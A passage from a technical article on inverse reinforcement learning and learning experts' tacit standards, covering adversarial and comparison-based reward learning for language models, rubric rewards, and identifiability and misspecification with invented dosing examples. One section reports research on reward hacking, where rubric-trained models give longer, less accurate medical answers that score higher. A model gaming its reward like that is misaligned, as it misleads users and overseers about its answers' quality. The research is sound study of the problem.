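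Two people also read 50 texts per task that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. They noticed clear writing, a twist or surprising ending, and novelty, but often found these qualities hard to describe further. Judging novelty also requires knowing what everyone else has written. The full model had been trained on the rest of the collection, whereas the language model applying the criteria was given one text at a time.

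The gap measures what one trained network learned and one set of criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues say it is not proof of tacit knowledge, and they support the tacit explanation only by ruling out others. They could separate a group's shared but unstated preferences from differences between individuals only in peer review. No domain expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an experienced editor might write criteria that close some of the gap.

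The full model also does not show what the standard is. The researchers tried to name what it was using, with help from the two readers and an analysis of the network's internal features, but nothing they named closed more than 0.025 of the gap. An editor could use the model to sort submissions but could not learn from it why one was better than another.

### Teaching a language model from experts' answers

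Producing texts that people prefer is harder than predicting which texts they will prefer, but IRL offers a way to attempt it with only examples of good work. The situation is the question plus whatever the language model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Applying IRL to writing avoids two problems that make it difficult in hospitals. The dynamics are known exactly, because choosing a token adds it to the text, and a half-trained model can write thousands of bad answers without harming anyone.

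For language models, plain imitation is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Its weakness is that the model trains on experts' answers but then has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the experts' answers do not contain.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted adversarial IRL to this problem and called the result R-AIRL. It works as follows:

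1. The policy writes out its reasoning and an answer for questions that an expert has already worked through.
2. A program sorts the solutions into two piles. The good pile contains the expert's solutions and any of the policy's whose final answer matches the expert's. The bad pile contains the policy's other solutions, along with expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors.
3. A critic, which is another language model, reads a solution up to a given token and estimates the probability D that it belongs in the good pile. The reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), so a D of 0.8 earns 1.39 and a D of 0.5 earns nothing.
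4. The policy writes several solutions to the same question, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The program then returns to step 1.

The sorting prevents the policy from learning to sound like an expert without reasoning like one. If the good pile contained only experts' writing, the critic could do well by recognising their style, and the policy would learn to imitate it.

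Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions, which scored only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for plain imitation and for the best of these three versions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason contains medical questions.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
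| GSM8K, imitation | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K, R-AIRL | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, imitation | 48.1 | 47.2 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, R-AIRL | 50.6 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| MedReason, imitation | 65.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| MedReason, R-AIRL | 67.1 | 77.6 | 69.2 |

R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but only the gains in arithmetic are clearly larger than the margin of error. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results also makes a method look better than it is, although here the version that scored only the last token would have done better in the same seven comparisons. Scoring every token was less stable and in one case reduced arithmetic accuracy to 38 per cent.

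The learned reward could also help choose between solutions and locate mistakes. When the policy wrote 16 solutions and the critic picked one, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct arithmetic solutions and looked for the steepest fall in the reward. With the best critic, the steepest fall was within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance.

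However, all three benchmarks have known answers, and the sorting in step 2 uses the expert's final answer as an answer key. That works in arithmetic, where good solutions end at the same number, but two good editorials on the same subject may reach opposite conclusions. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a reward for reasoning from demonstrations, but they do not test whether it can learn a tacit standard.

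### A critic that compares two answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) removed the need for matching answers. Their critic receives a question and two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic sees only the finished answers, not the policy's reasoning.

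The critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 point when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get part of a point for a tie. In one setting a tie was worth 0.55 to the critic, slightly more than the 0.5 it could expect from guessing. The critic therefore does best to call a tie when it cannot tell the answers apart, so the policy doesn't receive random rewards just as it is becoming good. One language model plays both roles. The model also trains on old pairs of answers so it does not forget how to spot mistakes the policy has stopped making.

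| | Number puzzle, correct (1.5B model) | Mathematics, correct (7B model) | Poetry, preferred to the expert's poem (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Comparing critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

In the number puzzle, which asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 24, training with the critic worked almost as well as training with a program that checks the answers. In harder mathematics, the critic achieved a little over 60 per cent of the improvement over imitation that the answer checker did. The critic never had access to the checker, so these are good tests of the method, but they don't test whether it can learn a tacit standard, because people can define correctness in both tasks.

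Poetry is the only task without a known answer. The researchers used GPT-5 as the judge and instructed it to focus on literary qualities and on whether the poem did what the prompt asked. The method moved the model's poems much closer to GPT-5's preferences than imitation did. Whether poets or editors would agree is unknown. The policy might also have learned to copy features that the critic used to recognise human poems, whether or not those features made the poems better. This is hard to check because the standard exists only in the network's weights. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable critic to future work.

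### Writing the standard down

The rival approach is to ask experts for their criteria and train on those. A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores a piece of work, and in this kind of training the judge is usually a language model. If sᵢ is 1 when the work meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

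A rubric, like a reward function written as a program, is easy to read and to correct, but it can contain only what somebody managed to write down. Judging by the CreativePreferences results, what gets written down might be most of what matters in coding or journalism, but little more than half in some other tasks.

The best evidence for rubrics comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written training data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that domain experts wrote, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Most involve business writing, scheduling and other everyday professional work. Training a small model on these tasks raised the proportion of criteria it met on new tasks by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times larger that hadn't been trained on them. The small model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1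 points on two outside tests of following instructions.

Their account of how the experts wrote the criteria shows how much a short phrase can leave unsaid. Suppose someone writes a fluent summary of an economics article in Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish. A criterion based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The experts therefore had to restate what the user wanted before writing any criteria. They also tested each criterion on a language model and rewrote it if the model misapplied it. A criterion against alliteration in a poem failed because the model counted "his heart" as a violation, so the experts had to define poetic alliteration.

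This process makes some tacit knowledge explicit by showing experts where their descriptions are inadequate. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) started with even less of a rubric. At the investment company Vanguard, they had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. They then condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the important names and figures. Training with these criteria and an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to about 6 per cent over training with a simple pass-or-fail reward. The gain is modest, and the test used general-knowledge questions even though the method was meant for finance.

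Most of Mehta and colleagues' evidence is limited because rubrics supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The two outside tests of instruction following also use rubrics. If training damaged something that no criterion mentioned, these scores would not reveal it. Their separate experiment in a simulated company is less open to this objection, because the trained model also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of software tool use.

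### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage and found it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they used rubrics to train a language model on medical and scientific questions, then compared the model before and after training, with three leading models from different companies as judges.

Part of the problem was careless marking. When a weak model did the marking, the share of the trained model's newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39 per cent at the start of training to 65 per cent by the end. Typically, the marker gave credit when the answer contained only one of two things a criterion required, or when it only implied a claim. A much better marker kept the rate between 15 and 21 per cent.

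But good marking did not solve the problem. With the better marker, three judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are lopsided. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of penalising criteria it met fell slightly. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. They acknowledge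 that this is a correlation, but it fits experts' tendency to leave out what seems obvious to them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the damage largely to adding up the points. Suppose a rubric for a sick child has ten criteria worth one point each, one of which is to tell the parent clearly to seek emergency care. An answer that does this and meets three other criteria scores 4. If another answer fails to do it but meets eight others, it scores 8, although no doctor would rate it higher.

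Training a small language model on medical rubrics raised its score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on a separate set of criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Doctors had written the separate set to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

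The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then retrained the model with the same criteria, grouped so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. Its score on the doctors' criteria recovered to 34.9. When the judge instead gave one overall mark for the whole list, the score was 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent without changing the scoring gave only 27.1, so length was not the main cause.

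These results are good evidence that adding up points does harm, since the criteria stayed the same. But regrouping recovered only about a third of the loss. Even a version that merged all the criteria into a single group, leaving nothing to add up, reached only 36.9. Some of the remaining loss may also come from criteria that nobody wrote, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

Plain imitation did better on this measure than any of the rubric methods. A model trained to copy the example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on the doctors' criteria, higher than before training, but its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Good examples can apparently show a model what to leave out, which rubrics rarely do.

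The effect also varied by field. On comparable measures, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges from different model families, working without rubrics, preferred the rubric-trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but they suggest that a model may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end. Language models did all the judging, so professional editors might not see the same improvement.

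Spangher and colleagues found some reason for doubt when they used their written criteria to choose between stories. They ranked a pool of generated and human stories for each prompt, once with the criteria and once with the full model. The full model's top-ranked story was, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by the criteria therefore lost more on the full model's ranking than choosing by the full model lost on the criteria's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored full marks for escalation and payoff. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the full model gave more weight than the criteria to rhythm,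 subtext, ambiguity and voice. Spangher and colleagues have not yet trained a model on either set of scores, and they report no reader preferences between the stories.

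## Would unlimited demonstrations settle what the standard is?

Some of the ambiguity in the clinical studies came from limited records, and more data might remove it. But several reward functions would usually still fit everything a researcher saw, even if the researcher could watch the same doctors forever and knew exactly how each treatment affects patients and how the doctors' goals lead to their choices. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*.

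The easiest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which always satisfies Ng and Russell's conditions, as does any other constant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention a less obvious example, a function that rewards whatever the expert does in each situation and nothing else. If a reward function fits, so does the same function multiplied by 10, because rescaling doesn't change what a perfect optimiser does.

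*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) objects that the constant reward has misled people into thinking rewards can never be identified. A constant reward fits every behaviour only if the expert is assumed to optimise perfectly. An expert who chooses noisily, as in maximum entropy IRL, would pick at random if all rewards were equal, so a doctor who gives the low dose to 80 per cent of type A patients cannot have a constant reward. Rescaling the reward also changes noisy choices. In the dosing example, doubling the weights raised that share to 94 per cent. The scale stays hidden only if the researcher doesn't know how noisy the doctor is, because stronger preferences combined with more noise can produce the same choices.

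### Moving the credit from one step to another

A more stubborn ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the situation that follows. The new reward pays the doctor for reaching a situation with a high potential and charges the same potential on leaving it. Over a whole course of treatment, the additions are

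γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a last term. The last term is zero if the final situation has a potential of zero, and it approaches zero if the process never ends. Every course of treatment that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best course of treatment doesn't change.

In an invented example, a patient in shock can receive a high or a low dose. The high dose makes the patient stable and the low dose leaves the patient fragile. Either way, the patient then starts to recover and finally goes home. The discount factor is 0.5, so the second step counts half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much.

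| Step | "Home" reward | "Recovery" reward | "Conformity" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose: shock to stable | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable to recovering | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| Recovering to home | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for the high dose** | **1** | **5** | **0** |
| Low dose: shock to fragile | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Fragile to recovering | −8 | 4 | 0 |
| Recovering to home | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for the low dose** | **0** | **4** | **−1** |

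The recovery reward comes from the home reward with a potential of −4 for shock, 24 for recovering and 0 for every other state. For the conformity reward, each state's potential is the highest total reward still achievable from that state under the home reward: 1 for shock, 10 for stable, 4 for fragile and 24 for recovering.

The scores differ at every step, but the high dose always scores exactly 1 point more. A perfect optimiser would always give it, and a noisy one would give it about 73 per cent of the time, whichever column described their goals. But the columns describe people with very different goals. One wants to get the patient home and sees the treatment as a drawback. Another is rewarded when recovery starts but not when the patient is discharged. The third doesn't care about the patient and only avoids departing from the usual dose.

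In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy. They also proved that any other added reward can change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's results left open whether doctors value normal lactate for its own sake. If the reward can take any form, more records from the same unit cannot answer that question. A researcher who restricts the form of the reward may get an answer, but it will depend partly on the restriction.

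### What behaviour and comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. It assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the researcher knows the dynamics, and that the data really come from the assumed choice model.

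| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | The value of each situation, and how much worse the rejected actions are |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses | Potential shaping that gives all starting situations the same potential, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
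| Noisy comparisons of any fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

A researcher can learn less from a perfect expert than from one who sometimes makes mistakes. If a doctor always gives the high dose, the penalty for giving the low dose could be 1 point or 1,000. If the doctor gives the low dose 27 per cent of the time, the researcher can work out that the penalty is 1 point, provided they already know how the doctor's chance of error depends on the size of the penalty.

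The result for optimal behaviour also assumes that the expert takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time, which many people don't do. Suppose two drugs are equally good and a doctor always uses the same one out of habit. A reward function that scores the other drug lower fits the doctor's behaviour perfectly, so even unlimited records would not show whether the choice reflected a habit or a standard.

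Records of noisy choices also don't determine the reward for each outcome, because a policy depends only on the average reward of each action. Suppose a high dose brings the pressure into range 90 per cent of the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 90 for failure. If the rewards for success and failure can differ from dose to dose, no record of the doctor's choices could rule out the second pair. If they must be the same for every dose, the choices could rule it out, because a low dose that works 60 per cent of the time would average 36 under the second pair instead of 6 under the first.

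Researchers can settle this directly by asking an expert to compare two patients who received the same dose, one whose pressure recovered and one whose pressure did not, and say which result was better.

Comparisons of single steps can also distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In the three-step example, comparing the two whole courses doesn't distinguish the rewards, because the high dose wins by 1 point in every column. The expert could instead compare the step from recovering to home with the step from stable to recovering. An expert with the home reward would almost always prefer the first step, one with the recovery reward would almost always prefer the second, and one with the conformity reward would have no preference.

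However, this depends on the expert judging each step only by its own reward, as in the usual choice model. If people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, the advantage disappears. Potential shaping changes V*(s) and Q*(s,a) by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged, and unlimited comparisons by regret could not separate the three columns any better than demonstrations. An expert who says that reaching a stable condition is better than going home without a prescription may be judging the decision, the outcome or the prospects, and what we can learn about the standard from that comparison is different in each case.

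Error-free comparisons provide less information than noisy ones. With noise, an expert who prefers one option 90 per cent of the time probably sees a larger difference than one who prefers it 60 per cent of the time. Without noise, the expert's choices give only an order, such as full recovery above partial recovery above death. That order isn't enough to decide between a drug that guarantees partial recovery and an operation with equal chances of full recovery and death. If the three outcomes score 10, 8 and 0, the drug is better, but if they score 10, 2 and 0, the operation is. Asking experts to compare risky options would show how large the differences are.

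### When the reward can be pinned down

Cao and colleagues give an exact formula for the ambiguity that noisy behaviour leaves. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices spread out, with a known weight λ. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, then every reward function that fits has the form

R(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations. The numbers v(s) are the total values of the situations to the expert, and they can be anything. Whatever values the researcher picks, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

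Even unlimited demonstrations would not settle the standard, because they supply fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With n situations and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. A model with 200 situations and four treatments, like the one Bovenzi and colleagues used for hypotension, has 800 unknown rewards and 600 known quantities, which leaves 200 degrees of freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous measurements, so finer records of blood pressure would not remove the problem.

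The ambiguity arises because an expert's choice reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards the expert expects later. Cao and colleagues prove that a researcher can separate the two by observing choices made for the same reward under two discount factors or two sets of dynamics, if the two differ in the right way. This determines the reward up to an added constant.

They also consider rewards that depend on the situation but not on the action, as Fu and colleagues did in adversarial IRL. This restriction can determine the reward up to a constant if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. But some behaviour can't be explained by a reward of this kind, and a doctor who dislikes high doses for their own sake would violate the assumption.

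Kim and colleagues study experts who act for a fixed number of steps. The deadline helps identify the standard because potential shaping no longer cancels completely. The shaping leaves a bonus that depends on where the expert finishes, and this bonus would change the expert's behaviour near the deadline.

Kim and colleagues' main results assume maximum-entropy choice and actions whose results are certain. If the starting situation is also known, unlimited demonstrations determine the total reward of every course of action, up to a constant. Finding the reward of each individual action is harder. If every situation can eventually lead to every other and the deadline is long enough, it is possible if and only if the routes between situations do not force everyone into a fixed cycle. On a ward where day and night shifts strictly alternate, for example, nobody can choose to work fewer nights,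 so we cannot infer from their choices how unpleasant nights are. A single situation that can continue unchanged from one step to the next is enough to break the cycle. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a scientist studying what mice want in a maze to let the mice stand still.

These conditions fit medicine poorly because treatments have uncertain results, and a doctor whose shift is ending still cares what happens to the patient tomorrow. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes and allow for a known reward at the end. One set of conditions that guarantees the reward can be identified requires at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next situations. With four treatments, each situation could lead to at most four next situations. The reward may still be identifiable when this condition fails, but the researcher would have to check.

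Kim and colleagues also give an example in which actions have no effect on what happens next. The expert then behaves the same way whether one situation is worth 10 extra points or none. Likewise, a doctor's choices can't show how important an outcome is if no available treatment can influence it.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the researcher's question. The high dose is the best choice in all three columns of the shock example, so a program that only has to treat the same kind of patient could safely use any of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is harmless for most kinds of data they study, as long as the program looks for the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason shown in the example of the operation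 and the drug.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that noisily optimal behaviour determines how all policies rank in that environment, while perfectly optimal behaviour almost never does. If a doctor always gives the medium dose, the records don't show whether the low or the high dose is the worse mistake. This matters when the medium dose runs short, or when a program fails to find the best policy and has to settle for a reasonable one. The guarantees no longer hold if treatments start to work differently or if later rewards are weighted differently.

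Some researchers now aim only for a reward that is good enough for its intended use. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, aims to preserve how players respond to one another instead of recovering their exact rewards. Even this can be impossible when researchers observe only one pair of strategies.

The ambiguity is serious for anyone who wants to know what the professional standard is. A hospital that used the table to find out what its doctors care about would get three incompatible answers. It could build a good treatment program without learning which answer was correct.

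### Kripke's problem about rules

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes a similar problem, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their earlier answers fit both rules, and the sceptic concludes that no fact about the person determines which one they meant.

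The analogy with professional standards is close in cases the records don't cover. "Keep the dose low" and "keep the dose low unless the patient is over 110" fit the same records if no patient that old has ever arrived. Choosing the simpler rule is sensible, but the reason for choosing it doesn't come from the records.

The comparison with plus and quus fails for potential shaping. Plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57, so one more answer could separate them, although new rivals would always remain. The home and conformity rewards lead to the same decision for every patient, including future patients, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, so even infinite data could not separate them. This ambiguity is also milder, because the doctor still knows what to do next.

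Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert has a true reward function and prove only that the data do not identify it, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any such fact to find. Knowing what the person would answer in every possible case would not help, because people are disposed to make mistakes and a rule concerns what they *should* answer. IRL deals with mistakes by assuming a model of how the expert chooses, and that assumption can be wrong.

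Kripke's reply, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition when their answers agree with those of a community that would correct them if they went wrong. This resembles testing for a professional standard by whether colleagues enforce it, and it suggests looking at corrections as well as actions. But corrections are also data that can fit more than one standard. If colleagues object only when a doctor gives the low dose, their objections fit all three columns.

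### Choosing among the rewards that fit

One response is to keep every reward function that fits the demonstrations, called the *feasible set*, and act only where they all agree. This is the most honest option, and the researcher can use the set to choose what to ask an expert next. But if the choice model assumes perfect optimisation, the set always includes useless reward functions, such as a constant one, so its members may agree on very little in a new problem.

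The size of the set does not necessarily show how much the ambiguity matters. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to measure the distance between rewards in the set, but warns that the result depends on how the rewards are represented. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping can look far apart even though the same treatment is optimal under both.

A program that has to act anyway needs a way to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set of rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The rest average over the set, which Lazzati and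 Metelli consider a reasonable compromise.

Averaging over reward functions requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every reward function with scores between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are observed. They designed weights without this bias and derived the average exactly. For a perfectly optimal expert, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the expert's action in each situation the expert visits and 0 for every other action there. For a maximum-entropy expert who visits every situation, the average is ln π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the expert takes action a in situation s.

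So when nothing else is known, averaging all the rewards that could explain an expert's choices gives a reward that favours repeating them. Adversarial IRL produced the same reward for the two doses before Fu and colleagues restricted it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, the best policy for this average reward is also best for the true reward. But if the high dose became much less effective for type B patients, the average reward would still favour it, because the doctor used to give it 90 per cent of the time.

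Their simulations show the same tendency. On a 10-by-10 grid, they reversed the controls so that the command to go left moved the agent right. The policy based on the average still largely repeated the expert's commands in the squares the expert had visited. These simulations were small and assumed exact knowledge of the expert's policy, and the method does not yet work for large or continuous problems. Still, the results show how much of IRL's advantage over copying comes from assumptions about the reward.

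The remaining response is to make such assumptions openly. The dosing example produced a unique pair of weights because it assumed that only the chance of safe pressure and the amount of drug mattered, and that each unit of either always counted the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a different kind of knowledge. It can penalise rewards that make actions nobody took look optimal, then picks the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. This seems promising because professionals may find it easier to name a clearly bad way of working than to state their standard. However, the choice of bad policy still influences which reward is picked.

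Other assumptions are closer to conventions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that selects one reward from each group of equivalent ones, which allows precise statistical estimates. A researcher might, for example, set the reward for giving no drug to zero in every situation. The result is then unique, but it may be wrong. If doctors actually dislike withholding treatment from very sick patients, that dislike will appear in the estimates as merit in the drugs, however many patients the records cover.

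## What if professionals do not choose the way the algorithm assumes?

Unlimited records leave several possible standards open even if the researcher knows how a doctor's goals lead to the doctor's choices. Nobody knows this about real people, so every IRL method has to assume a choice model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common:

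- *Optimality*: the expert always takes a best action.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the expert takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is again the expected total from taking a and then acting optimally. The larger β is, the rarer mistakes are.
- *Maximum causal entropy*: the expert maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping choices spread out.

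Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy agree about single decisions, such as the choice between two doses, but they can differ over several steps. Suppose two diagnostic tests are equally useful, but the first leaves three equally good treatments available and the second leaves only one. A Boltzmann-rational doctor would choose each test half the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, a maximum-entropy doctor would choose the first test three times as often as the second.

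People are more complicated than any of these models, and Skalse and Abate note that data from human subjects differ observably from data simulated with the models. The mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people choose is called *misspecification*.

### Why the records cannot supply the choice model

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that records of people's actions cannot reveal how they choose unless we make some assumptions first. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns goals into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

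Take the doctor in the dosing example, whose reward gave 8.96 for safe pressure and −2.04 for each unit of drug. At least three kinds of doctor would leave exactly the same records:

- A competent doctor has these goals and usually chooses the better dose.
- An inverted doctor has the opposite goals, −8.96 and 2.04, but usually chooses the dose that serves them worse.
- A creature of habit has no goals and simply gives the low dose to 80 per cent of type A patients, 10 per cent of type B and so on.

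Observing type B patients earlier ruled out a doctor who was trying to keep the pressure out of the safe range, but it cannot rule out the inverted doctor, whose incompetence cancels the bad intentions for every patient. This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains under a correct choice model, because watching the doctor in new environments doesn't reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy a program adopts could be at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

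Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. A short program can run the simplest explanation that fits the records to get the doctor's behaviour, and a few more lines can describe a creature of habit that behaves the same way. The creature of habit is therefore never much more complicated than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so simplicity cannot separate the competent doctor from the inverted one.

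They argue that the true explanation is probably longer than these, since it has to specify where and by how much the person goes wrong. This step is weaker than the rest, and they present it as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgments about what counts as irrational differ between cultures and even within one person over time. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

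The argument applies only to an observer who assumes nothing beyond simplicity. People work out each other's goals all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an algorithm too. We can reasonably assume that professionals' choices depend on their aims and usually further them, which excludes both the inverted doctor and the creature of habit. Training, examinations and colleagues' corrections make this assumption plausible, although it does not come from the treatment records.

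Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help as well. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and believe that her hand is stronger, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe that his is stronger. The call fits both explanations, but she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from how confident Bob seems in the second. Similarly, a researcher who knew which measurements a doctor checked before choosing a dose could reject some explanations that fit the dose equally well.

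Even with these assumptions, when a good doctor's choice differs from the optimal one under a reward function, it is hard to tell whether the doctor made a mistake or the reward function omits part of the standard.

### Which errors the usual models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out how far the expert can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes wrong, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker test of correctness requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger test requires it to rank all policies correctly.

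| Assumed model | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right and the expert uses every action tied for best | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only α is wrong |

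The Boltzmann result is encouraging because a researcher who assumed β was 2 for the dosing doctor, when it is really 1, would halve both weights but still recover the same standard of 23 percentage points per unit of drug.

The results are much worse for errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. If either is wrong at all, neither test is guaranteed to succeed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error in either is not guaranteed to give a similar reward, as Skalse and Abate had presumed it would in 2023. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one.

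In an invented case, a doctor can send a recovering patient home today, which scores 0, or keep the patient one more day. The doctor's discount factor is 0.90, but the researcher assumes 0.95.

| | Keeping the patient | Sending them home tomorrow | Total at 0.95 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival reward | −94 | 100 | 1 | −4 |

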